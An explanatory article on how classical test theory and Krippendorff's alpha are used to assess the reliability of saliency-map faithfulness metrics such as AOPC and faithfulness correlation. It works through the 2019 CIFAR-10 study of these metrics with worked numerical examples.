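# Psychometric reliability analysis of saliency faithfulness metrics

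## Saliency maps and the metrics that score them

A saliency map scores each part of an input, usually each pixel of an image, by how much it mattered to one of a model's outputs, such as the probability of "dog". Developers use these maps to find out why a classifier went wrong, and a clinician might use one to check that a diagnosis rests on medically relevant parts of a scan. The many procedures for producing the maps, called saliency methods, often give different maps for the same prediction, so researchers have built saliency metrics, which are formulas that score how faithful a map is. A faithful map accurately represents how the model behaved on that input, as defined in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026). Some authors call this fidelity.

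Psychometric reliability analysis checks whether a saliency metric's scores are consistent, using statistics that psychologists apply to mental tests. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) brought the approach to saliency metrics in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*.

### The methods

A few saliency methods recur throughout the experiments, which mostly explain the outputs of convolutional neural networks, a standard kind of image classifier.

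- Sensitivity scores a pixel by the size of the gradient, meaning how fast the class score changes when the pixel changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it with one backward pass through the network and kept the largest value across the colour channels.
- Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's own value. The result can be negative, which marks a pixel as evidence against the class.
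- Deep Taylor decomposition splits the output score among the neurons of the layer below, then splits each neuron's share again, and so on down to the pixels. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. Its scores are never negative.
- SHAP scores a feature by how much the expected output changes once the feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, also gave a fast approximation for neural networks, Deep SHAP.
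- LIME switches patches of the image on and off, records the outputs and fits a linear model to them. A patch's weight in that model is its score.
- Grad-CAM works from the last convolutional layer. It weights each of the layer's feature maps by the average gradient for the class, adds them up and keeps the positive part. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, got maps of only 14 by 14 cells for some networks.

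Experimenters often add Sobel edge detection as a baseline. It gives high scores wherever brightness changes sharply and does not use the model, so it cannot explain what the model did. Its output can still look convincing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared edge maps with saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using a network trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection. Some of the saliency maps looked strikingly similar to the edge maps. They also replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and the maps from one popular method, Guided Backpropagation, hardly changed. A map's sensible appearance is therefore weak evidence that it is faithful.

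### Why there is no true map

Nobody has a correct map to compare saliency maps with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if we already knew what was important to the model, we would not need to estimate it.

Human annotation does not show what a model relied on. In an example from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), a box around a cow records where the cow is, but the model may have relied on the grass. Formal requirements are too weak to identify the right map. Montavon and colleagues ask that relevance scores be non-negative and add up to the model's output, but a map that spreads relevance evenly over the whole image satisfies both conditions, as does one that assigns it all to the first pixel. Tomsett and colleagues tried generating images by rule so that they would know the right answer, but this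 restricted them to very simple models, and the results did not resemble what they later saw with more complex ones.

There may be no single true saliency map. Suppose a model can recognise a cat from either ear alone. Removing one ear changes nothing and removing both ruins the prediction, so how much credit each ear deserves depends on the rule for dividing it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the main families of methods and conclude that all of them depend on choices like this, such as which value represents an absent feature.

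### Scoring a map by removing pixels

Without a true map to compare against, researchers usually test a saliency map by experimenting on the model. If the map ranks pixels correctly, removing the top-ranked ones should quickly worsen the prediction, and removing the bottom-ranked ones should barely change it.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) turned this into a number in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. Take an image $x$ and let $f(x)$ be the model's output for the class it predicted. Remove pixels one step at a time, most relevant first, and write $x^{(k)}$ for the image after $k$ steps. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is the average drop in output over $L$ steps:

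$$\mathrm{AOPC}(x) = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\left[f(x) - f(x^{(k)})\right]$$

The divisor is $L+1$ because the original sum starts at $k=0$, where the drop is zero. The score is called AOPC-MoRF when the procedure starts with the most relevant pixels, and higher is better. Starting with the least relevant pixels instead gives AOPC-LeRF, where lower is better. Both scores depend only on how the map ranks the pixels.

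The faithfulness correlation, F, uses the sizes of the scores as well. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) introduced it in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. Perturb pixel $i$ alone to get the image $x_i$, record the change in output, restore the pixel and go on to the next:

$$\Delta_i = f(x) - f(x_i), \qquad F(x) = \rho(R, \Delta)$$

Here $R$ is the list of relevance scores in the map, $\Delta$ is the list of output changes, and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation. A map whose scores are proportional to the changes gets an F of 1. Because F removes one pixel at a time, it misses joint effects. In the cat example, both ears would show a change of zero.

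Many papers report deletion and insertion curves, which Petsiuk and colleagues popularised. A deletion curve plots the class probability against the fraction of pixels removed, most relevant first, and a small area under it is good. If both metrics use the same steps and remove pixels in the same way, AOPC-MoRF is $f(x)$ minus the average height of the deletion curve, so the two rank the maps of any one image identically. An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred canvas and adds the most relevant pixels back first, and a large area under it is good. Both tests are still in common use. *Saliency-R1* (2026) applies them to a model that takes images and text, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses the insertion area minus the deletion area as its faithfulness score.

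### A four-pixel example

In an example image with four pixels, removing each pixel alone lowers the model's output by 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 respectively. The drops add up, so removing the first two together lowers it by 0.6. Map A ranks the pixels in the correct order, and Map B swaps the top two. For F, each map gives its pixels relevance scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, from highest ranked to lowest.

| | Total drop after steps 1 and 2, most relevant first | AOPC-MoRF | Total drop after steps 1 and 2, least relevant first | AOPC-LeRF | F |
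|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.4, 0.6 | 1.0 / 3 = 0.333 | 0, 0.1 | 0.1 / 3 = 0.033 | 0.98 |
| Map B | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.8 / 3 = 0.267 | 0, 0.1 | 0.1 / 3 = 0.033 | 0.68 |

AOPC-MoRF separates the maps, but AOPC-LeRF does not, because its two steps start from the lowest-ranked pixels and never reach those on which A and B differ. For this reason, *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) classes AOPC-MoRF as a "high-end" metric and AOPC-LeRF as a "low-end" one. If map A had used the scores 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, its F would have risen to exactly 1, while both its AOPC scores would have stayed the same.

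The two metrics disagree about A and B because removal stops early. If it continues until all four pixels are gone, AOPC-MoRF is 0.48 for A and 0.44 for B, while AOPC-LeRF is 0.22 for A and 0.26 for B. Each map's two scores sum to 0.70, the total drop, so either score determines the other and both favour A. This holds whenever the drops from individual pixels add up and every pixel is removed. Neither condition is realistic, so the metrics can disagree in practice. Pixels interact in a real network, and experimenters stop early on purpose. Samek and colleagues stopped after removing about 16% of the image, and Tomsett and colleagues after at most 100 of 1,024 pixels.

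### What replaces a removed pixel

A classifier needs a full grid of numbers, so an experimenter cannot remove a pixel, as the example assumed, but can only replace its value. The common replacements all have drawbacks. Replacing a pixel with the dataset mean does little if the pixel was already close to the mean, and Tomsett and colleagues note that setting every pixel along an edge to the mean changes the edge's contrast but leaves the edge visible. Random colours destroy more information but add speckle that natural photographs lack. Blurring looks more natural but can leave enough information for a good classifier to infer the rest.

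Replacing pixels can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region pasted onto a plain canvas, which the classifier may well label a balloon. They chose a blurred canvas for insertion and a constant value for deletion, because blurring small regions hardly affected the classifier in deletion.

Perturbed images are unlike the training images, so a model's output may fall because the input is unfamiliar rather than because the removed pixels mattered. Hooker and colleagues trained a network that classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image. But a network they trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so the damaged images still held most of the information a classifier needs. Much of the first network's drop was therefore probably due to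 unfamiliar input. Stopping the perturbation early limits this problem, which is why Gevaert and colleagues mask at most 15% of the pixels, but nobody can say in advance how much perturbation is harmless for a given model.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, identifies two more choices that can affect a score, the size of the patch removed at each step and whether the experimenter tracks the predicted class or the correct one. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) objects that insertion and deletion measure only the output, while a perturbed image may produce the same output through a different internal computation from the one the map is meant to explain.

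### Scoring a method and scoring a map

AOPC and F, as defined above, score one map of one image. Papers usually report their average over a test set, which is a score for the saliency method. That average may be enough for a developer choosing a method for general use. But for someone who must act on a single prediction, it is a poor guide to the quality of that prediction's map if scores vary widely between images. For example, a method whose maps all score 0.3 has the same average as one whose maps score 0.6 on half the images and 0 on the rest.

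Some tests can produce only the method-level score. The best known is ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which Hooker and colleagues designed to solve the problem of unfamiliar images. They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the top-ranked fraction of pixels in each image with the mean colour, train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its test accuracy. The further accuracy falls, the better the method. They first tested the idea on artificial data with 16 features, of which only 4 carried information, and ranked those 4 last. Accuracy dropped quickly without retraining, even under this worst possible ranking, but with retraining it held steady until the informative features began to be removed.

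That accuracy comes from a network trained on an entire modified dataset, so no part of it can be assigned to one image's map. Changing one map among many thousands would barely affect it. Retraining also produces a different network, which can learn to use pixels that the original ignored. Gevaert and colleagues add that the shape of the blanked-out area may itself reveal the class. They conclude that ROAR measures how informative pixels are in the data, not how the original model used them. Hooker and colleagues concede that the evaluated model is not the one explained, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original too. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) weakens that defence. It reports that processing maps without using the model or the data often improved the ROAR score, apparently because the test favours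 blurry maps, even though such processing cannot add information about the model.

Tomsett and colleagues left ROAR out of their study because it cannot score individual maps and its repeated retraining requires a lot of computation. They tested the reliability of AOPC and F, which give each map of each image its own score.

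## Reliability in test theory and its translation to saliency metrics

Psychologists cannot observe a person's intelligence or anxiety directly, so they have no correct value to compare a test score with. Researchers who score saliency maps have much the same problem. Psychologists can still check whether test scores are consistent, and most of their statistics for doing this come from classical test theory, which began with Charles Spearman's work in 1904.

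### True scores and error

Classical test theory treats an observed score $X$ as the sum of a true score $T$ and an error $E$:

$$X = T + E$$

The true score is the average the same instrument would give over infinitely many repetitions. Revelle and Condon (2014), in *Reliability*, use the example of a man whose walk to work takes 16 minutes one day, 15.5 the next and 16.5 on the third. The best estimate of his true score is 16 minutes, and the half-minute differences are error.

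Saliency metrics can have errors of this kind too. Suppose a developer computes the AOPC of a map by replacing pixels with random colours. A second run with new colours will give a slightly different score. The true score is the map's average score over all possible draws of colours, and the error is the difference between one run's score and that average.

The theory assumes that errors average out to zero and are unrelated to the true scores. The variances then add up, and reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from true scores:

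$$\sigma_X^2 = \sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2, \qquad r = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_X^2}$$

If the true scores of a set of maps have a variance of 0.03 and the errors have a variance of 0.01, reliability is 0.03 / 0.04, or 0.75. On another set of maps, whose true scores have a variance of only 0.0025, reliability would be 0.2 with the same error variance. A metric's reliability therefore depends on how much the true scores of the maps it scores differ from each other.

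Nobody can observe $T$ or $E$ separately, so researchers must estimate reliability. Spearman's solution was to measure everything twice. If the two measurements share a true score and have independent errors of equal variance, their covariance is $\sigma_T^2$ and their correlation is $r$. The developer could score every map twice, with new colours each time, and correlate the two sets of scores. If the developer reused the same colours, the errors would not be independent, and the two sets would match perfectly however much the colours affected the scores.

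The reliability a metric needs depends on its use. Petersen's online textbook chapter *Reliability* cites a recommendation by the psychometricians Nunnally and Bernstein of about 0.70 for early research on groups, at least 0.90 for decisions about individuals, and preferably 0.95 if those decisions are important. Individual decisions need higher reliability because errors largely cancel in a group average but remain in full in a single score. The standard error of measurement, which is the typical size of the error in one score, is $\sigma_X\sqrt{1-r}$. In the example with a reliability of 0.75, it is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, so a map that scores 0.5 could easily have a true score of 0.4 or 0.6. Such a metric may be reliable enough to compare the averages of two saliency methods but too noisy to judge one map.

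When scores are unreliable, the highest ones also tend to be too high. Revelle and Condon describe trainee pilots whose scores have an average of 50 and a reliability of 0.5. If a pilot scores 70, the best estimate of their true score is only 60, because high scorers tend to have been lucky as well as skilled. Similarly, a developer who picks the highest-scoring of many saliency maps should expect it to score lower on a second measurement.

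### The ceiling on validity

A metric is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Tomsett and colleagues could not test validity without true saliency maps, so they tested reliability instead, reasoning that a valid metric must be reliable. If that is right, evidence that a metric is unreliable is also evidence against its validity, even when the true map is unknown.

The exact form of the premise is a ceiling. Let $Y$ be the target, in this case the actual faithfulness of each map, supposing that such a quantity exists. Errors unrelated to $Y$ add nothing to the covariance between $X$ and $Y$, but they do add to the variance of $X$, so they shrink the correlation:

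$$\rho(X,Y) = \rho(T,Y)\,\sqrt{r} \;\le\; \sqrt{r}$$

A metric with a reliability of 0.25 can have a correlation of at most 0.5 with faithfulness, and one with a reliability of 0.81 can have a correlation of at most 0.9. The squared correlation is the share of the variance in faithfulness that the score accounts for, so a metric with a reliability of 0.25 can account for at most a quarter of that variance.

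Low reliability therefore limits validity without removing it. The textbook page *Assessing the reliability of a measurement* gives the example of a mother whose estimates of her son's intelligence change wildly from day to day but are right on the whole. Her average estimate would be useful even though any single one is not. Spearman and William Brown worked out how fast averaging helps. The average of $n$ equally good measurements with independent errors has a reliability of

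$$r_n = \frac{n\,r}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

Averaging nine runs that each have a reliability of 0.25 gives a score with a reliability of 0.75, which raises the ceiling on its correlation with another measure from 0.5 to 0.87. If random colours cause the low reliability, a developer can fix it by using more computation to average more runs.

The $r$ in the ceiling formula is the share of variance that is not error, but a statistic called "reliability" may not estimate that share. Suppose SHAP is more faithful than sensitivity on some images and less faithful on others. A perfectly valid metric would then rank the two differently on different images, and a statistic that counted those changes as error would set the ceiling too low. The textbook page illustrates the general point with a university course that has an exam and a research project. The two parts are supposed to measure different things,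 so it is not a flaw if students' marks on them disagree.

### Consistent scores that measure nothing

A metric can be reliable without being valid. For example, a metric could ignore the saliency maps and score the methods in alphabetical order, giving deep Taylor decomposition 5 points, edge detection 4, gradient times input 3, sensitivity 2 and SHAP 1. The scores would be the same for every image and every repetition. With no measurement error, the ceiling on validity would be 1, but the scores would have nothing to do with faithfulness.

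Researchers can also check reliability by testing whether the scores of different methods rise and fall over the same images. This metric fails that check because its scores never change from image to image, but adding each image's average brightness to all five of its scores would make it pass. The methods' scores would then rise and fall together perfectly, although the ranking would still be alphabetical and the metric would still measure nothing of interest.

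Test theory allows this because a true score is only the long-run average of a particular instrument's scores, which need not be true in the ordinary sense. Revelle and Condon warn that this average includes any systematic bias in the instrument. The *Reliability* chapter of the online textbook *Individual Psychometrics* calls the term a misnomer for this reason. For example, someone who always holds the same sack of potatoes on the bathroom scales will get the same wrong weight every time.

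Real saliency metrics can have this kind of bias. For example, replacing pixels with the dataset mean always leaves edges visible. If this makes maps that highlight edges look less faithful than they are, repeating the measurement will reproduce the error, and the reliability coefficient will include it in the true variance. So failing a reliability test can be a reason to reject a metric, but passing one is weak evidence that the metric works.

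### People, tests and raters

To apply these ideas, Tomsett and colleagues had to decide what corresponds to a person taking a test. They proposed the following translation.

| Psychological testing | Saliency metrics |
|---|---|
| The person tested | The neural network |
| A battery of tests | The saliency methods |
| The raters who give the tests | The input images |
| The scoring rule | The saliency metric |

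For example, a photo of a frog provides five tests of the network, one for each saliency map computed from it, and AOPC-MoRF turns each map into a score. A photo of a truck provides five more scores in the same way. Each metric has its own table of scores, with one row per image and one column per saliency method.

Tomsett and colleagues call the analogy imperfect and use it mainly as a guide to choosing statistics. One reason it fits badly is that the network takes the role of the person, and there is only one network. In an ordinary study, raters score many people, and a reliable test tells those people apart. With only one network, there are no such differences, so the variance must come from another source. When researchers ask whether the images produce the same ranking of saliency methods, the scores are supposed to tell the methods apart. The methods have therefore taken the place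 of the people, although the translation lists them as tests.

Treating an image as a rater is also odd, because human raters normally judge the same performance, whereas each image gives the network a different input and produces a different set of maps. This affects what a low reliability score means, since the results for two images may differ because the maps really do differ in quality.

Later studies of image classifiers kept the analogy. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) repeats it almost unchanged. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) keeps the images as raters but describes the saliency methods as scoring the tests, whereas in the original version the metric does the scoring. This does not change the calculation, because in both versions the metric produces one ranking of methods per image.

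### Four kinds of reliability

Measurement error has many sources, and each kind of reliability covers some of them. Tomsett and colleagues took four kinds from J. P. Peter's 1979 review of psychometrics in marketing research and redefined each for saliency metrics.

| Kind | Usual question in psychology | Question in the 2019 study |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-rater | Do different raters give the same assessments? | Does a metric rank the saliency methods the same way on every image? |
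| Inter-method | Do different tests of the same thing agree? | Do a metric's scores for different saliency methods rise and fall over the same images? |
| Internal consistency | Do the items within one test agree? | Do different metrics agree about maps from the same saliency method? |
| Test-retest | Does the same test give the same result later? | Left out |

For inter-rater reliability, they compared the rankings of methods across images using Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic that is 1 when the ranking is the same for every image and about 0 when the rankings are random. They also considered measuring how much a method's scores vary between images, but decided not to rely on this because some images may be harder to explain than others, so a wide spread need not be a fault. Gevaert and colleagues refer to the alpha measure as "ranking consistency".

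To measure inter-method reliability, the researcher takes each pair of saliency methods, ranks the images by their scores under each method, and computes Spearman's rho, the correlation between the two rankings. The nearest equivalent in ordinary testing is parallel-forms reliability, where students take two versions of an exam with different questions, and a good pair of versions ranks the students in the same order.

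The two checks can give opposite results for the same table of scores. The example below uses two imaginary metrics, P and Q, to score maps from three saliency methods, A, B and C.

| | P: A | P: B | P: C | Q: A | Q: B | Q: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Image 2 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Image 3 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

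Metric P ranks A above B above C on every image, so its inter-rater reliability is perfect. But the methods' scores change slightly from image to image in ways that do not match, and rho is −0.5 for every pair of methods. Metric Q gives every method its best score on image 1 and its worst on image 3, so rho is 1 for every pair, yet each image produces a different ranking. P would be more useful for choosing a saliency method, and Q for finding images that are hard to explain.

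A good metric may not need high inter-method reliability. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* argues that scores should rise and fall together because all the methods are applied to the same model. That would follow if some images were hard for every method. But saliency methods are not interchangeable, unlike parallel versions of an exam. If they fail on different images, a valid metric should have low inter-method reliability.

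In 2019, Tomsett and colleagues did not measure test-retest reliability. They considered it irrelevant because the saliency methods and the model are deterministic, meaning that they give the same output every time. The maps are therefore repeatable, but not all of the scores are, because one of the two perturbations in the study used random colours. They also computed F from a random sample of pixels, which added more randomness. Scoring the same maps again with new colours and new pixels would have shown how much of the disagreement came from these random choices.

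### When metrics disagree with each other

The term "internal consistency" differs most from its usual meaning. In psychology, it describes agreement among the items within a single test, such as the questions on an anxiety questionnaire. Researchers usually report it as Cronbach's alpha, which is a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha. Tomsett and colleagues use the term for the correlation between separate metrics, such as AOPC-MoRF and F. "Between-metric agreement" is a clearer name, and psychologists would usually call it evidence of convergent validity, meaning that different ways of measuring the same thing give similar results.

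Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between two such attempts by methods that are as different as possible. They see the two as regions on a continuum. Agreement between AOPC-MoRF with mean colours and AOPC-MoRF with random colours is near the reliability end, since both versions perturb the same pixels in the same order. AOPC-MoRF and F are less similar, because F perturbs pixels one at a time and uses the sizes of the relevance scores. But both change pixels and record the same output, so agreement between them would be only modest evidence of validity.

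Campbell and Fiske had good reason to insist on different methods. In data on schoolchildren from 1934, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The method of measurement mattered far more than the trait. Two saliency metrics could similarly agree because both respond to the same side effect of replacing pixels.

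Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, found signs of this in explanations that describe patterns inside a language model, called concepts, rather than scoring parts of the input. Their faithfulness measures correlated at about 0.5 on average, and measures agreed more when they shared a way of perturbing the model or measuring the change in output. Most of their results come from Pythia-70M, a very small model.

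Their translation from test theory is also closer to the original. Each measure is a test and each concept takes the place of a person, so there are many concepts to tell apart. They reserve the term "internal consistency" for agreement between subsets of the data, and classify agreement between faithfulness measures as convergent validity. They also checked test-retest reliability and found that it was low for a measure that relied on a language model's randomly sampled answers. They dropped that measure and three others with low reliability before assessing validity. A similar translation for saliency maps would treat each map as a person and the metric as the test.

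Calling a low correlation poor reliability suggests that the metrics are noisy, while calling it poor convergent validity suggests that they measure different things. Tomsett and colleagues conclude from their results that the metrics measure different things, even though they use the reliability label. Gevaert and colleagues use these correlations to find which metrics capture different aspects of a map and which are redundant, and they do not treat a low correlation as a defect in itself.

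Noise and real differences can also be hard to tell apart. Revelle and Condon give the formula for the correlation between two imperfect measures whose errors are independent:

$$\rho(X_1,X_2) = \rho(T_1,T_2)\,\sqrt{r_1\,r_2}$$

If two metrics measure exactly the same thing with a reliability of 0.25 each, their scores will correlate at only 0.25. To show that two metrics measure different things, a researcher therefore needs to know their reliabilities as well as their correlation.

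### The design of the 2019 study

Tomsett and colleagues posted their study in 2019 and published it in the AAAI 2020 proceedings. They used a single convolutional network and a single dataset, CIFAR-10, which contains colour photos of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. They trained the network on 45,000 images, held out 5,000 for validation and used the standard test set of 10,000 for the experiments. The network had six convolutional layers in three blocks and classified 86% of the test images correctly. They left out bias terms, the constants normally added in each layer, because these cause difficulties for some saliency methods.

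For every test image they produced five maps, one each from sensitivity, gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition, Deep SHAP and the edge-detection baseline. They chose well-known methods with different assumptions and did not try to include every available method.

They then scored the maps in these ways:

- AOPC-MoRF and AOPC-LeRF, removing one pixel per step for up to 100 steps, or about 10% of the image. They recorded results at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 steps.
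- F, estimated from 100 randomly chosen pixel positions, because perturbing all 1,024 pixels of every image would have taken too much computation. They used the same 100 positions for every image.

They computed each score twice, once replacing pixels with the dataset mean and once with random colours. For AOPC they also scored 100 random pixel orderings on every image to measure chance performance. They perturbed single pixels because larger patches require an assumption about how large the important features are. In these small images, one pixel covers about 0.1% of the area, a share comparable to that of the 9 by 9 patches that Samek and colleagues removed from much larger photos.

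The network gave its predicted class a probability above 0.99 on 59% of the test images. Changing one pixel probably has little effect on such a confident output, so the output changes used in F's correlation are tiny.

The large test set makes the averages precise for this network, but it gives no information about other networks. Tomsett and colleagues state that their results show saliency metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are. They chose one model so they could study the metrics in depth, and they advise anyone using a saliency metric to repeat the checks on their own model and data.

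## Whether images agree on the ranking of saliency methods

A developer who compares saliency methods on a test set usually wants to use the best-scoring one on new images. That is safest if the metric ranks the methods in much the same order on every image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic from content analysis, in which several people independently code the same texts.

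### Computing alpha

In content analysis, coders assign values to units, for example ratings of tone to newspaper articles. In the 2019 study each image takes the place of a coder, each saliency method is a unit, and the value is the method's rank on that image. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, gives the general form:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The observed disagreement, $D_o$, is the average squared difference between the values that different coders gave to the same unit. The expected disagreement, $D_e$, is the average squared difference between any two values in the table, regardless of unit. $D_o$ is zero when the rankings are identical and about equal to $D_e$ when they are random.

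Suppose a metric ranks three saliency methods on four images as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Image 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The first step is to decide how far apart two ranks are. For ordinal data, Krippendorff measures the distance between ranks $c$ and $k$ by how many values in the data lie between them. If $n_g$ is the number of times rank $g$ occurs, the squared difference is

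$$\delta_{ck}^2 = \left(\sum_{g=c}^{k} n_g - \frac{n_c+n_k}{2}\right)^2$$

In a complete ranking without ties, every rank occurs once per image, so with $m$ images each $n_g$ equals $m$ and the formula simplifies to $m^2(c-k)^2$. The factor $m^2$ appears in both $D_o$ and $D_e$ and cancels, so the squared rank difference $(c-k)^2$ gives the same alpha.

The second step is to calculate the observed disagreement, $D_o$. Four images make six pairs. Method A has the ranks 1, 1, 1 and 2, so three pairs agree and three differ by one place, which gives an average squared difference of 3/6, or 0.5. Method C also gets 0.5. Method B has the ranks 2, 2, 3 and 1, whose squared differences add up to 8, for an average of 1.333. The mean of the three averages is $D_o$ = 0.778.

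The expected disagreement, $D_e$, is the mean squared difference over all pairs of the twelve pooled ranks, which are four 1s, four 2s and four 3s. There are 66 pairs. The ranks differ by one place in 32 pairs and by two in 16, and they are equal in the rest. The squared differences add up to 32 + 64 = 96, so $D_e$ = 96/66 = 1.455. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.778/1.455 = 0.465.

The metric puts A first on three images out of four, but alpha measures agreement on the whole order. Method B lands in every position and accounts for more than half of the disagreement. A developer who only wants to know the best method would learn more from the share of images on which each method comes first.

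Alpha also depends on the difference function. If any two unequal ranks counted as equally different, alpha in the example would be only 0.16. Similarly, *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) reports that when five people rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles, alpha was 0.76 with the ratings treated as ordinal and 0.48 with them treated as unordered categories. Tomsett and colleagues refer to Krippendorff's textbook for the calculation and do not name their difference function. The interpretation below assumes the ordinal one, which is the natural choice for rankings.

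### Alpha as an average correlation

For complete rankings, alpha has a simpler meaning. Let $n$ be the number of methods, $m$ the number of images, and $\bar\rho$ the mean Spearman correlation over all pairs of images. If $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s ranks on two images, Spearman's formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Rearranged, this gives an average squared difference per method of $(1-\rho)(n^2-1)/6$ for that pair of images. Averaging over all the pairs gives $D_o$:

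$$D_o = (1-\bar\rho)\,\frac{n^2-1}{6}$$

The ranks from 1 to $n$ have a variance of $(n^2-1)/12$, and the expected squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance. Krippendorff's calculation never pairs a value with itself, which makes the average slightly larger:

$$D_e = \frac{n^2-1}{6}\cdot\frac{nm}{nm-1}$$

Dividing one by the other leaves

$$\alpha = 1-(1-\bar\rho)\,\frac{nm-1}{nm} = \bar\rho + \frac{1-\bar\rho}{nm}$$

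In the example, one pair of images has a correlation of 1, four pairs have 0.5 and one pair has −0.5. The mean is 0.417 and the correction is 0.583/12 = 0.049, which add up to the same alpha as before, 0.465. Hayes and Krippendorff call the two-coder version of ordinal alpha identical to Spearman's rho. By this formula alpha is a little higher, but the difference approaches zero as the number of units grows. With the five methods and 10,000 images of the 2019 study, the correction is at most about 0.00002, so alpha is effectively the average correlation between the rankings from two randomly chosen images.

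When there are many images, alpha is also the share of the total variance in ranks that comes from differences between the methods' average ranks over all images. This matches the definition of reliability in test theory, with saliency methods in place of the people tested. Alpha will therefore be low if the methods are about equally good, because their average ranks will differ little.

When only two methods are compared, alpha corresponds directly to the size of a majority. If method A ranks above method B on a fraction $p$ of the images, the correlation between any two images is either 1 or −1, and it averages $(2p-1)^2$.

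| Images that rank A above B | Alpha |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 |
| 68% | 0.13 |
| 85% | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.81 |

So alpha can look poor even when a metric ranks the same method higher on a large majority of images. If it does so on 17 of 20 images, alpha is below 0.5.

Alpha cannot distinguish random rankings from polarised ones. If a metric ranked the methods in one order on half the images and in the reverse order on the other half, alpha would be about 0, the same as for random rankings. Yet a developer who could tell the two groups of images apart would find that metric very informative. Tomsett and colleagues write that negative values indicate systematic disagreement. This is true for two images with opposite rankings, but a third image's ranking cannot be the reverse of both, and with five methods and 10,000 images the lowest possible alpha is about −0.0001.

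### The 2019 results

Tomsett and colleagues calculated alpha for F and for both versions of AOPC, with and without the edge-detection baseline. These are their values for F and for selected AOPC step counts.

| Metric | Mean colour, with edges | Random colours, with edges | Mean colour, no edges | Random colours, no edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| AOPC-MoRF, 20 steps | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
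| AOPC-MoRF, 60 steps | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| AOPC-MoRF, 100 steps | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC-LeRF, 20 steps | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| AOPC-LeRF, 60 steps | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| AOPC-LeRF, 100 steps | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

The highest value is 0.48, for AOPC-MoRF after 100 steps with the mean colour and edge detection included. Leaving out edge detection lowers it to 0.37, and also switching to random colours lowers it to 0.13. At 0.13, the root-mean-square difference between a method's ranks on two images is 1.47 places, compared with 1.58 if the four methods were ranked at random, so the order on one image barely helps predict the order on another. An average over 10,000 images can still be stable because the disagreements largely cancel out.

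The low values are not explained by chance in which test images were chosen, since the 99.9% confidence interval for the highest value is only 0.46 to 0.50. However, these intervals assume a fixed set of saliency methods. Dropping one method lowered alpha from 0.48 to 0.37, far outside the interval, so the narrow interval does not apply to other sets of methods. The values also come from one small network, and agreement between images varies across studies.

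#### More steps

Agreement rises with the number of steps for both versions of AOPC under every condition. For AOPC-MoRF with the mean colour and edge detection, alpha is 0.29 after 20 steps, then 0.38, 0.42, 0.46 and 0.48, so most of the gain comes early. A likely reason is that 20 pixels are only 2% of the image. The network was more than 99% confident on most of the images, and removing so few pixels may change its output so little that tiny differences decide the ranking. More steps produce larger changes, and AOPC averages over all of them.

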